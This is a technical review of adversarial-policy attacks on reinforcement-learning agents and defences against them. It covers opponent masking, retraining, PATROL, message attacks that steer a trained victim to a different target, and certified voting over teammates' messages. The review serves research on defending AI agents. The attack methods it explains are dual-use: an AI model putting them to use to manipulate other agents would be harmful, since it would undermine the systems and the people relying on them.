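An experiment by Bui and colleagues shows that win rate alone can be misleading in sumo. They masked the adversary instead of the victim, setting the part of its observation that described its opponent to zero. One adversary, trained with Gleave and colleagues' method, had won 22% of its Sumo Humans matches and lost 39%. With the mask, it won none but lost only 17%. The rest were draws, so its combined rate of wins and draws rose from 61% to 83%.

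In the same experiment, Bui and colleagues blinded a normal blocker in You Shall Not Pass, and its win rate fell from 38% to 1%. The win rate of the adversary trained with Gleave and colleagues' method fell only from 56% to 48%, so its success did not depend much on seeing the runner. For Kick and Defend, all ten figures for blinded goalies are identical to those for sighted ones. Over 1,000 matches per pairing, chance alone would normally make some figures differ by a point or two, so this row may be a copying error.

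### Ants, humanoids and the number of inputs

Sumo was the only contest that Gleave and colleagues could run with both a humanoid and an ant body. They used it to test whether an attack works better when the adversary controls more of the victim's inputs. The adversary controls 24 inputs with the humanoid body and 15 with the ant body. Earlier research on image classifiers had suggested that networks are easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions.

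The adversaries won much less often in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans, as Gleave and colleagues had predicted. Weights & Biases saw the same difference in its training curves, from one run per game. The re-implementers' attack failed against all four ants. Each ant beat its own adversary in 60% to 69% of matches, about as often as it beat a lifeless opponent, and won only 34% to 44% against normal ants. There was therefore no successful attack for masking to defend against in this game, and masking lowered the ants' win rates against every opponent.

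The re-implementers suggest that the number of inputs might matter because more inputs allow far more combinations, and training will leave more of them unexplored. However, the difference between 15 and 24 inputs is modest. In the simplified calculation for the runner, the strongest possible push on a motor command grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so a humanoid's would be only 1.6 times as strong as an ant's. That could matter if victims fall over only when the push exceeds some threshold, but it doesn't obviously explain why the attack would fail completely.

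Balance may be a better explanation. Gleave told Filan that ants are more stable than humanoids because they have four legs and a lower centre of mass. An ant can apply a constant force to its joints without falling over, whereas a humanoid has to keep correcting its balance. An adversary could therefore disturb both victims' movements equally and bring down only the humanoid. Gleave added that the two factors are hard to separate in robotics, because bodies with more joints are generally harder to control.

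Draws also complicate the comparison. Bui and colleagues found that a victim in Sumo Ants could easily draw by dropping to the ground without touching its opponent. They concluded that their adversaries had learned to play for draws at the expense of wins. An adversary's win rate can therefore be low because draws are easy, regardless of the number of inputs. This applies less to the results of Gleave and colleagues, whose rules counted such a fall as a loss.

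Filan suggested a match between an ant and a humanoid, with the ant as the adversary. The victim would have a humanoid's poor balance, but the adversary would control only 15 of the victim's inputs. Gleave liked the idea, but it would have required training new victims. His team had deliberately attacked OpenAI's published agents so that nobody could blame the results on poor training.

Researchers could test the same question with a partial mask instead of a new body. They could freeze nine of the 24 opponent numbers in a humanoid wrestler's observation, leaving 15, train a new adversary against that wrestler, and compare this adversary with one that controls all 24. Both victims would have the same body and weights. The researchers would first have to check that the partly masked wrestler could still beat a lifeless opponent as often as before.

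## Retrained runners and a blocker that trips them

The adversary that beat the runner in You Shall Not Pass apparently won without touching it. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner to resist that adversary, the next adversary tripped it. Masking does not protect against tripping and may make it easier, because the runner cannot see the obstacle it needs to step over.

The researchers arrived at the tripping adversary while testing a different defence, which was to retrain the runner instead of masking it.

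### Two ways of retraining the runner

Fine-tuning continues training a network from its current weights. To fine-tune the runner, Gleave and colleagues reversed the roles in their attack. They froze the adversary and trained the runner against it, using the same algorithm and settings that had produced the adversary. One fine-tuned runner played only the adversary, while another played either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each match.

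Both runners learned to beat the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. Both could still see their opponent, so a runner can learn to resist this adversary without having the opponent's position masked.

The runner that had trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Neural networks often lose skills this way because each update adjusts the weights to suit the current opponent, and nothing in the training rewards the network for staying good against anyone else. Including the normal blocker in training prevented most of the damage, but that blocker still won 57% of its matches, up from 48%.

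The table gives each runner's win rates. The last column is the hardest test, since it uses an adversary trained against that particular runner.

| Runner | Original adversary | Normal blocker | Adversary trained against this runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14% | 52% | 14% |
| Masked | 99% | 22% | Unknown |
| Fine-tuned on the adversary alone | About 90% | Far below 52% | About 14% or less |
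| Fine-tuned on both opponents | About 90% | 43% | About 14% or less |

Against the original adversary, fine-tuning on both opponents is a better defence than masking. It gives nearly the same protection and reduces the runner's performance against the normal blocker by 9 points, compared with 30 for masking. But an attacker who can train the original adversary can also train a new one to beat the fine-tuned runner.

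### The new adversaries

Gleave and colleagues froze each fine-tuned runner and repeated the attack from the beginning. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. According to the slides, one had an 88% win rate against a fine-tuned runner. Fine-tuning had protected the runners only against the original adversary.

Like the original adversary, the new ones lie on the ground, but they win by tripping the runner. The one in the slides also won 76% of its matches against the original runner, which it had never trained against. The original adversary wins only about 10% against the fine-tuned runners. Tripping may carry over better because a leg in the way can bring down any runner with a similar stride, whereas a confusing pose has to exploit the weights of a particular network. However, the original runner is also easy to confuse, so some of the 76% may have come from confusion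 rather than tripping.

Gleave and colleagues find this encouraging. They argue that fine-tuning seems to protect against attacks that rely on confusion, so the new adversaries had to trip the runner instead. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. An adversary stops improving in training once it has found something that works well, so the new adversaries may have found tripping first even if some confusing poses still worked.

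In a follow-up project on defences, which Gleave and colleagues mention in their slides, researchers trained many runners and blockers for You Shall Not Pass and counted how often the two robots touched. They found two groups of pairings. In one, the blocker's win rate depended on the number of contacts, and the blockers won by making the runner trip and fall. In the other, the blockers won without any contact. The original claim that the adversary never touches the runner came from watching matches, so this count is independent evidence that a blocker can win through the runner's observations alone.

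### Why masking cannot prevent a trip

Let *b* stand for what the runner observes of its own body, *o* for the blocker's position and *c* for the constant that replaces it. The two runners choose their actions as follows:

normal runner: a_v is drawn from π_v(· | b, o)

masked runner: a_v is drawn from π_v(· | b, c)

Until the robots touch, *b* depends only on the runner's own earlier actions and on chance, so the blocker cannot affect how the masked runner moves. The mask therefore prevents any adversary, including one trained against the masked runner, from winning by confusion alone.

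Masking also makes the runner predictable. A normal runner may swerve or lift its foot when it sees a leg on the ground, but the masked runner keeps running as if the blocker were still at its starting position, and it can detect an obstacle only by hitting it. The adversary can see the runner's joints and has millions of practice steps to learn where the runner's feet will land.

The fine-tuned runners could see the blocker and still tripped over it. A runner with less information is unlikely to do much better against an adversary trained to trip it.

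The masked runner nearly always beats a lifeless blocker, so an adversary has to put its body in the right place to trip the runner reliably. The normal blocker stops the masked runner in 78% of matches. It cannot do this by confusing the runner, which cannot see its position, so it must obstruct the runner physically, by tripping it or in some other way.

That result already limits how good a defence the mask can be. A policy's guaranteed win rate is its win rate against the opponent that is worst for it. The masked runner's guaranteed win rate is at most 22%, because it wins only 22% of the time against the normal blocker. By the same reasoning, the limit is 14% for the normal runner and 12% for the fine-tuned runner in the slides. The masked runner has the highest limit of the three, but only it has not faced an adversary trained to beat it. Such an adversary would probably lower its limit,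 perhaps below the others.

### The missing test

Both teams that tested the masked runner used an adversary trained against the runner with normal sight. The masked runner's 99% win rate therefore shows only that it is immune to that adversary. Nobody appears to have published a test with an adaptive adversary, one trained from the start against the masked runner.

The experiment would be easy to run, since researchers would only have to replace the normal runner with the masked one and repeat the training. They should train several adversaries from different random starting points, as Gleave and colleagues did in the original attack, because a single failed run could just mean that the adversary learned badly.

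A quicker check, which needs no training, would be to play the existing tripping adversaries against the masked runner. Gleave and colleagues do not discuss this pairing. If the masked runner fell about as often as the normal one, masking would not have protected it against this attack. If it usually stayed up, tripping must depend partly on how a runner reacts to seeing the blocker. For instance, the blocker might induce the runner to take a longer step and land on the blocker's leg. Even then, an adaptive adversary might find a way to trip a runner that does not react to it.

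The masked runner learned to play with sight and then lost it, so its 22% against the normal blocker reflects both the missing information and a network that never learned to play without it. Training a runner blind from the start would help separate these two effects. Such a runner might lift its feet higher at every step, or vary its path at random so that the blocker could not predict it. It might also learn the basics sooner. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies adversaries with a restricted view of the game, suggests that hiding part of an adversary's observation can help its early training by simplifying the input. But however well it trained, a blind runner still could not dodge a blocker it had not yet touched.

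### Retraining in rounds

If a new adversary beats the retrained runner, the obvious response is to retrain the runner again. Gleave and colleagues hoped that repeating this would protect against a range of adversaries.

The simplest form of retraining can cycle between the same strategies. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Suppose the victim wins if the coins match, and starts out showing mostly tails. The adversary learns to show heads every time. The retrained victim then also shows heads every time, the next adversary switches to tails, and the victim switches back to tails. Each retrained victim beats the adversary it trained against but loses to the next one. A victim that chose heads or tails at random with equal odds would win half its games on average against any opponent, but training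 against an adversary that always shows heads rewards the victim for always showing heads instead.

Similarly, when Guo and colleagues ran ten rounds of alternating retraining in larger games, the win rates never settled. The games were the strategy game StarCraft II, a simulated game of Pong, and You Shall Not Pass. They also cite *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, a 2021 paper by three of the same researchers, as evidence that retraining helps only against the adversary the agent was retrained against.

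Continuing to train against old opponents should make such cycles less likely, since a runner that forgets how to beat one of them soon loses points. The follow-up project that counted contacts tried this. Its runner played the normal blocker in half of its matches and newly trained adversaries in the rest. Each side trained for increasingly long periods while the other stayed fixed, to give it time to find a good response. The win rates eventually settled when there was one adversary. With five, the runner usually ended up losing, and the resulting runners were easy to beat. The researchers attributed this to the runner having to cope with six different opponents using a network the same size as each blocker's.

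Settled win rates don't prove safety either, because a runner that appears to have beaten every adversary in its training may have met only weak ones. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to keep moving under attack, warns of a similar problem. An attacker rewarded only for reducing the robot's reward may stop improving, leaving the robot to adapt too closely to a weak attacker. The paper instead rewards the attacker directly for causing safety failures.

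### Training against the hardest available opponent

PATROL replaces this cycle with a search for a Nash equilibrium. Let V(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium pair (π₁\*, π₂\*) satisfies

V(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂)

for every π₁ and π₂. The right-hand side is the useful part for a defender. Whatever policy π₂ an attacker trains, player 1 never gets less than V(π₁\*, π₂\*), so its partner in the equilibrium is already as harmful as any adversary could be.

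To look for such a pair, Guo and colleagues train several pairs of players at once, though their main experiments used only two. They repeatedly find the opponent in the pool that does best against each player, then train the player against that opponent with PPO. Ordinary self-play would instead use the latest opponent or a random older one. After training, they play all the final policies against each other and keep the strongest for each side.

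Guo and colleagues trained new adversaries against these players, a test that the masked runner has not been through. They used both the original attack and a stronger later one. In every game, the adversaries won less often on average than the player's own training partner did. Adversaries trained against ordinary self-play agents, by contrast, won more often than those agents' training partners did.

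The guarantee can still be low. In You Shall Not Pass, player 1 won only 24% of its matches against its PATROL partner, though Guo and colleagues do not say whether player 1 is the runner or the blocker. They acknowledge that the guaranteed win rate varies from game to game and that they cannot promise a particular one. If the pair were at an equilibrium, no player in the same role could guarantee more than 24%, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that the player is weak.

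The pair is less certain to be at an equilibrium than the term "provable defence" suggests. The proof assumes a smooth value function and a pool large enough to contain the strongest possible opponent for each player. A pool of two pairs is unlikely to meet that second condition in a game between humanoids. The attack results do not settle the matter, because the adversaries did worse than the training partner. The attack therefore failed to find even the strongest known opponent, and it could have missed a stronger one too.

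The figures for Sumo Humans also have a problem. The table gives player 1 a 49% win rate against player 2, and player 2 a 72% win rate against player 1. These add up to 121%, so they cannot both be right for the same matches. The figures for You Shall Not Pass do add up to 100%.

PATROL made players better against normal opponents as well as harder to exploit, whereas masking lowered the runner's win rate against them by 30 points. Guo and colleagues tested their players in You Shall Not Pass against the agents OpenAI had published. OpenAI's two agents won 13% and 32% of their matches against PATROL's players, but 28% and 38% against players newly trained by self-play. However, PATROL increased training time for this game from 24 hours to 41.5, while a developer can add a mask to a finished network without any training.

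### Limits outside two-player contests

PATROL requires two players with exactly opposed interests. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an attack for settings with more participants. It reports that PATROL defends effectively against this attack in a zero-sum game with one victim and one adversary, but argues that the method does not extend to settings with more agents. With several other agents, a defender would have to consider what combinations of them could do, and the pair of inequalities above no longer describes the problem.

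*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) trains a victim against adversaries that lower its reward, but restricts them to policies that are a best response to some other player. This excludes opponents that hurt the victim by playing in a way that would make no sense against anyone. In a strictly competitive game like You Shall Not Pass, however, the restriction does not exclude any worst-case adversary, because the blocker that does the most damage to a runner is by definition a best response to that runner, even if it lies on the floor for the whole match.

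## Later attacks that work through what the victim sees

Masking removes the victim's view of its opponent to test how much the victim depends on it. An attacker can instead leave that view intact, estimate when the victim depends on it most, and act at those moments. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in an attack and tests it in You Shall Not Pass and a simulated game of Pong.

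### A bonus for changing the victim's next action

The original adversary received a reward only for winning. Wu and colleagues kept that reward and the PPO algorithm, but added a term to the quantity that the adversary's training maximizes. The term compares two versions of the victim's next time step. In a recorded practice match, the victim had observation o_v and took action a_v. If the adversary had moved differently one step earlier, the victim would have had observation ô_v and taken action â_v. The added term is

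L_ad = ‖â_v − a_v‖₁ − ‖ô_v − o_v‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The first part rewards the adversary for changing the victim's action, and the second penalizes it for changing the victim's observation. For example, a movement that changes the observation by 0.3 and the action by 0.9 scores 0.6. A larger movement that changes them by 1.0 and 1.2 scores only 0.2. A victim trained by self-play usually picks a good action, so a very different action in nearly the same situation is probably a worse one.

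The attacker doesn't have the victim's network, so it trains two networks of its own on practice matches. One, H, predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The other, F, imitates the victim by predicting its action from its observation. The attacker needs more access than in the original attack, because it has to record the victim's observations as well as its actions. When Wu and colleagues replaced F with the victim's real network, the adversary won about as often in both games, so the imitation was good enough.

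### When the opponent's position matters most

The full training objective is L_ppo + λ·L_ad, where L_ppo is the usual PPO objective and the weight λ changes at every time step. To calculate λ, the attacker first measures how sensitive F's predicted action is to a small change in each input. It then runs F a second time with altered inputs, setting everything except the opponent's entries to zero and multiplying each of the opponent's entries by its sensitivity. The weight depends on how far the two predictions differ:

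I = ‖F(o_v) − F(o_v ⊙ g ⊙ M)‖∞

λ = 1 / (1 + I)

Here g is the list of sensitivities, M is a list with 1 for each of the opponent's entries and 0 for all others, ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry, and ‖·‖∞ takes the largest single difference. If the opponent's entries alone almost reproduce the victim's action, I is close to 0 and λ is close to 1. If the two predictions differ by 3, λ is 0.25.

This calculation is nearly the reverse of masking. It is also a rough measure, as the toy runner from the first section shows. The fallen blocker's pose contributed 0.93 to a hip command of 1.29. If we leave out the sensitivities, I is 0.36 and λ is 0.74. With the blocker in its starting position, the opponent's entries contributed only 0.14 to a command of 0.50, yet I and λ are the same. In a network that adds up its inputs, this version of the weight depends only on the victim's own entries, not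 on how much the opponent matters. The real networks are not simple sums, and the sensitivities change the result, so experiments are needed to test whether λ picks out useful moments.

### Sixty per cent against fifty

In You Shall Not Pass, Wu and colleagues attacked OpenAI's published runner. Their adversaries won about 60% of matches on average, compared with about 50% for those trained by the original method. They also reached a 50% win rate after about 11 million training steps instead of 20 million. In Pong, where the researchers trained their own victim by self-play, their adversaries won 100% of matches on average, compared with 90% for the original method.

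The 50% for the original method is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to random starting conditions. They averaged eight training runs, whereas the earlier figure came from the best of five. By that average, an adversary trained with the original method wins barely more often than the normal blocker, which wins 47% or 48%.

Several variations tested whether the changing weight was responsible for the improvement. With λ fixed at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.08, the adversary won about 50% of the time, no more than without the added term. With random sensitivities it won about 40%, and with real sensitivities, calculated in three different ways, it won about 60% in each case. The sensitivities therefore seem to contain useful information. However, the fixed weights were all very small, while the calculated weight can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so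 a larger fixed weight might have worked as well.

If the timing does matter, this adds to the masking result, because the original mask hides the opponent for the whole match and so cannot show whether the runner depends on the opponent's position all the time or only at certain moments. In Pong, Wu and colleagues plotted each input's importance over time and found that the importance of the opponent's entries rose and fell during play.

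### A push also changes the next action

The higher win rate does not show that the adversary wins through what the runner sees. The added term rewards any change in the runner's action, whatever caused it. If the blocker knocks the runner's leg, the runner's joint positions and contact forces change, and so does its next action. The network H predicts the whole observation, including joint positions and contact forces, so the adversary can earn the added reward by hitting the runner as well as by confusing it.

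Making the penalty for changing the observation up to four times as heavy hardly affected the results, even though this penalty should discourage hard collisions, which alter many entries at once. A stricter version of the attack would keep the runner's own entries as recorded and change only the opponent's entries before predicting the action, so that contact would earn no bonus.

Pong has a similar problem. The adversary's paddle accounts for only four of the 13 numbers the victim observes, which counts against the idea that an adversary needs to control many inputs. But the adversary also hits the ball, so it could win every match by returning shots the victim can't reach, even with its paddle masked.

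Wu and colleagues retrained the runner against their adversary, and it then won more than 95% of its matches against that adversary. The retrained runner won only 16% on average against an ordinary blocker, less than the 22% Gleave and colleagues reported for the masked runner. Wu and colleagues did not test a masked victim or count contacts.

### Masking the victims of a stronger attack

Three of the four researchers ran the missing masking test on another attack, in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. The attack trains an adversary to maximize its own expected reward minus the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game, that is the same as maximizing its own reward. The subtraction matters in games with draws or points for intermediate achievements, where an adversary can collect rewards without hurting the victim.

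The researchers trained adversaries against victims that could observe their opponent, then set the opponent's entries in the victims' observations to zero. The table gives the victims' results in percent, first without the mask and then with it. The loss rates were calculated from the published win and draw rates.

| Game | Wins, original attack | Losses, original attack | Wins, newer attack | Losses, newer attack |
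|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48 → 97 | 52 → 3 | 26 → 98 | 74 → 2 |
| Kick and Defend | 45 → 97 | 55 → 3 | 14 → 94 | 86 → 6 |
| Sumo Humans | 34 → 12 | 35 → 32 | 22 → 25 | 47 → 33 |
| Sumo Ants | 57 → 37 | 9 → 5 | 15 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| StarCraft II | 18 → 65 | 36 → 2 | 1 → 4 | 98 → 76 |

In You Shall Not Pass, the newer attack won 24 percentage points more often than the original across repeated training runs, but the masked runner beat it just as easily. The adversary trained by Wu and colleagues therefore probably also depends on the runner seeing it, since both attacks target the same kind of victim in the same game. The result also shows that masking works when the masked entries hold zeros instead of a realistic starting position.

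The kicker's results support the claim by Gleave and colleagues that masking helps in Kick and Defend too. They contradict the later re-implementation, whose masked kickers could hardly score against a lifeless goalie. The mask cannot have disabled this kicker, since it won 94% of its games. Still, 97% is surprisingly high, because even kickers with normal sight won only 50% to 70% against the untrained goalies in the original experiments. Different kickers or rules may explain part of the gap.

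The sumo results also help explain those of the re-implementation, which reported only its masked wrestlers' wins. In these results, the masked humanoid's wins against the original attack fell from 34% to 12%, but its losses also fell slightly because the missing wins became draws. In Sumo Ants, the newer adversary aims for draws by jumping to the ground before any contact, and the mask made almost no difference to this tactic.

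The StarCraft II results show most clearly why it is risky to infer how an attack works from its win rate. Masking raised the victim's win rate against the original attack from 18% to 65%, but against the newer attack only from 1% to 4%. The researchers suggest that the newer adversary may simply play better. It learned to gather resources and build an army before interfering with its opponent, and hiding that army from the victim does not weaken it.

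### Attackers that take no side

In all these games, the attacker is the victim's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead gives the attacker control of bystanders. In its StarCraft II experiments, the victims command one army and usually fight another controlled by the game's built-in program. A third group of neutral units shares the map but cannot attack the victims directly. These units moved at random while the victims trained. The researchers then froze the victims' policies and trained some of the neutral units to make the victims fail.

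The attackers do not know the victims' rewards, so the researchers defined rewards for two ways of causing failure, damaging the victims and delaying their task. The attackers also observe only part of the map. An LSTM estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome, and the researchers trained it so that its estimates for a match add up to a score based on the final result.

The researchers also tested the attack in a simple driving simulator. The victims' success rates were:

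| Setting | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed armies of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The paper attributes these failures to indirect influence through the shared environment, which could mean several things. A neutral car can brake in front of a victim or block its lane, and a neutral soldier may stand in an army's path. The soldier's movements could also confuse the victims if they observe it, but the paper does not say whether they do. The neutral units might also change how the built-in opponent behaves. Without a masking test, the results cannot show how much of the damage came from what the victims saw.

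Lim and Soh's road experiment is still the best evidence that a bystander can do harm just by being seen. Like the robots in that experiment, the StarCraft victims trained beside a third party that moved at random, so they may have the same gap in their training, but their attackers had more ways to interfere.

### Hiding the opponent leaves the bystander in view

Suppose the victims do observe the neutral agents. If we add *n* for the neutral agents to the earlier notation for the runner (*b* for its own body, *o* for the opponent, *c* for the constant), the victim's actions come from

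normal victim: π_v(· | b, o, n)

victim with its opponent masked: π_v(· | b, c, n)

The second policy still depends on *n*, so an attacker that controls the neutral agents can influence the victim as before. The mask may make this easier by removing information the victim could have used to recover. Masking *n* as well would prevent this influence, but the agents would still be physically present, and a car that cannot observe the vehicles around it will hit some of them even without an attacker. A designer also cannot mask only the hostile vehicles without first knowing which ones they are.

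Other defences had mixed results. CAMP, a training method that aims for guaranteed resistance to small distortions of an agent's observations, raised the success rate under attack from 28% to 44% at the intersection, but only from 4% to 6% in the one-against-one StarCraft game. The small gain in StarCraft fits an attack that works either physically or through observations, because a neutral unit that can walk anywhere on the map can change the victim's observation by much more than a small distortion.

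Retraining the victims against fixed attackers raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80% on a StarCraft map with six units against eight. Their success rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%, a drop twice as large as the one masking caused for the runner against its normal opponent. PATROL did better in the one-against-one game, with success rates of 82% under attack and 98% without. But after the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the success rate under attack fell to 38%.

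## Hiding messages, hiding parts of a map, and a game where nothing can be hidden

Masking made the runner win less often against the normal blocker because the positions that confused the runner also helped it dodge. In other settings, it is easier or harder to hide what an agent sees of others without hiding information it needs. An agent loses nothing by ignoring a message that has no effect on its task, but a Go player cannot play if it ignores its opponent's stones.

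### Messages that have no effect on the game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, studied an attacker that can do nothing except send messages. At every time step, the victim observes the true state of its task, *s*, followed by a few extra numbers, *m*, that the attacker chooses. For any two messages m and m′,

P(s′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, m′, a)

R(s, m, a) = R(s, m′, a)

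where P is the probability that action *a* leads to the next state s′, and R is the reward. The message therefore changes neither what happens next nor what the victim earns. A real attacker might rent a billboard that appears in a self-driving car's training videos, or add tags to the content that a recommender system learns from.

Unlike the runner, this victim is still learning. The attacker fixes a rule, m = f(s), before the victim's training starts, and never sees the victim's actions or weights. A given state always comes with the same message, so the attacker cannot give the victim unfamiliar inputs during training, as the fallen blocker may have done to the runner.

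Such an attack has no effect on the simplest kind of learner, a tabular agent, which keeps a separate entry for every combination of state and message. Suppose a task has two states, and one attacker sends A in state 1 and B in state 2, while another does the reverse. An agent facing the first attacker only updates its entries for 1A and 2B, and an agent facing the second only updates 1B and 2A. If the entries for each state start out equal, both agents act with the same probabilities, earn the same rewards on average and learn equally well. Lu and colleagues prove this for any number of states and messages.

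A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so an update for one state can spoil its action in another, much as fine-tuning against the adversary alone made the runner forget how to play against the normal blocker. This makes an attack possible. Lu and colleagues also prove that a learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it with the messages present. The messages can slow such a learner down, but they cannot lower the reward it finally reaches. The proof does not cover PPO with a neural network, which is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

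To find harmful messages, the researchers trained a new victim from start to finish with PPO, keeping the attacker's rule fixed, then adjusted the rule to lower the average reward of later victims. In Cartpole, where the victim balances a pole on a moving cart, they repeated this for more than eight million victims. This took only two hours on four graphics processors, but a real attacker would need a good copy of the victim's training process to repeat it.

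The Cartpole victim observed four numbers describing the cart and pole, plus two sent by the attacker. Victims that received adversarial messages learned far worse than those that received random messages or zeros. When the researchers instead trained the sender to help, victims learned faster than usual. They ran the same comparison on a swinging pendulum, a robot arm and a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

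Lu and colleagues also examined how the adversarial messages harmed the victims in Cartpole. They divided each victim's experience into ten parts, from the start of an attempt to its end, and calculated how each part would change the network's weights. The changes from early and late parts worked against each other when the messages were adversarial, but pointed in similar directions when the messages were helpful. This fits the explanation that the attack makes the network forget in one state what it has learned in another.

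Replacing messages with zeros is a form of masking, and in the pendulum task it did almost no harm. Victims that received only zeros did about as well as victims with no message inputs. However, random messages slightly helped learning in that task even though they had no effect on the game, perhaps because they presented the state in a form that was easier to learn from.

### Removing messages before training

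Lu and colleagues also built a more ambitious attack in two stages. One attacker sends messages while the victim trains, so that the victim learns to associate certain messages with certain actions. A second attacker then uses those associations to control the trained victim. In one task, the victim learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle. After training, the second attacker made it reach for a yellow circle instead, almost as accurately as an agent that controlled the arm directly.

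The attacker had never trained against that victim. It succeeded because the messages sent during the victims' training made different victims respond alike. In the pendulum task, ten victims trained with these messages reacted to a given message in nearly the same way, whereas the reactions of victims trained with random messages varied much more.

A mask added after training would stop the attacker from steering the arm. But by then the victim has learned to act on the attacker's messages, so replacing them with a constant might also disrupt its normal behaviour. Lu and colleagues did not test this. Removing the messages before training avoids the problem, since the victim never learns to depend on them.

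The designer first has to know which inputs to remove. Lu and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the task to filter out anything an outsider might control. They doubt a program could easily find these inputs, because the attacker's messages depend on the state and so contain information about the task.

They also attacked existing inputs instead of adding new ones. Earlier research had found that a Cartpole agent needs only some of its four state numbers. Tampering with the unnecessary ones harmed learning about as much as adding messages did. Tampering with all four did far more harm, because the attacker could make two different states look the same. Masking would not help there, because it would hide the cart and pole from the victim altogether.

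### Voting over subsets of messages

Messages from teammates are harder to give up because they are often useful. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that keeps most of the messages' value even when some are false.

One of the test games, FoodCollector, has nine agents on a shared map. Each looks for food of its own colour using six short-range sensors. An agent that sees a teammate's food sends that teammate its own location and the distance to the food. The agents' movements do not affect each other, so one agent can harm another only by sending a false message. An agent that ignored all messages would be safe but would take much longer to find its food.

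The defence is called Ablated Message Ensemble. In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages, and an attacker can replace up to C of them with anything. During training, when all messages are genuine, the agent receives a random subset of *k* messages at each step and learns to act on those alone. After training, it runs the same network on every possible subset of *k* messages. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, such as eight directions of movement, it takes the action chosen for the most subsets. If its action consists of numbers, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each number across the subsets.

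For the median to be safe, more than half of the subsets must contain no false message:

(N − 1 − C choose k) > ½ × (N − 1 choose k)

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick *k* things from *n*. If fewer than half of the messages are false, subsets of one message always satisfy this. Larger subsets give the agent more information per decision but are more likely to include a false message. For an agent that receives eight messages, the numbers are:

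| False messages | Messages per subset | Possible subsets | Subsets with no false message | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 15 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 56 | 20 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 28 | 10 | No |

Suppose the agent computes a driving speed from each pair of the eight messages and takes the median, and two of the messages are false. The 15 pairs of genuine messages give speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, and the attacker makes the other 13 pairs give 200. When we sort all 28 speeds, the middle two both come from genuine pairs, so the median lies between 40 and 50. Whatever the false messages contain, the attacker can move the median only within that range.

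Staying within the range is usually safe. But if half of the genuine pairs lead the agent to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the median could take it into the obstacle.

Voting needs a stricter condition because genuine pairs can disagree. If eight of the 15 genuine pairs lead north, seven lead east and the 13 other pairs all lead south, the agent goes south. An action with at least 14 votes has support from at least one genuine pair, because the attacker can influence only 13. The agent can count the votes at every step, so it knows when the guarantee applies, provided it is right about how many messages might be false.

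### The cost of voting

The agent gives up some reward when nobody is attacking, because each decision uses fewer messages. Sun and colleagues report this loss only in charts, which show that the reward without an attack rises as the subsets grow. If each subset held all eight messages, there would be only one subset and no defence. Their experiments used pairs, the largest subsets that satisfy the median condition for two false messages.

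Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method also relies on genuine messages containing overlapping information. If only one teammate has seen the agent's food, its message appears in seven of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote those seven. The agent would then disregard a true and useful message, just as it is meant to disregard a false one.

The experiments suggest that this drawback is worth accepting when an attack is likely. Defended agents earned about as much reward with one or two attackers as with none, even when the attackers used reinforcement learning to find the messages that lowered the victim's reward most. Against a strong attacker, undefended agents, which trusted every message, sometimes did worse than agents that had learned to play without any messages.

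Sun and colleagues also trained agents against attackers directly, but these agents were no more robust than undefended ones. The researchers suggest that an agent cannot easily adapt when it does not know which messages are false and the attacker can change them by any amount.

With three attackers, agents that used pairs of messages no longer had a guarantee but still did much better than undefended agents. Using single messages would have restored the guarantee for continuous actions but lowered reward further.

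The agent also has to run the network 28 times for each decision instead of once. It can save computation by sampling only some of the subsets, but then the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Even agents that used a single random pair of messages did much better against two attackers than undefended agents, although only 54% of pairs (15 of 28) contain no false message.

The guarantee for a whole game is weaker than the one for a single action. When the agent votes and the condition holds at every step, its total reward is at least the lowest it could have earned from genuine messages with the unluckiest choice of subsets. That could be far below its average. For continuous actions, an attack can lower the expected reward by at most

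(ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ)

compared with an agent that acts on random subsets of genuine messages. Here ε_R and ε_P measure how much the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state can vary across the range of actions that genuine messages allow, and V_max is the largest possible total reward or loss. With a discount γ of 0.99, the division multiplies everything above the line by 100. The bound is therefore useful only when the genuine messages lead to almost the same action, or when small differences in action hardly matter.

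An agent can loosen this trade-off by finding and removing some of the false messages first. In a team of 30 with three false messages, the median condition allows subsets of up to five messages, and removing one false message raises this limit to eight. To find false messages, Sun and colleagues ran the network on each message separately and measured how far the resulting action was from the median. In a test with two hacked teammates and six honest ones, the hacked ones stood out, but the researchers do not guarantee that the method is accurate.

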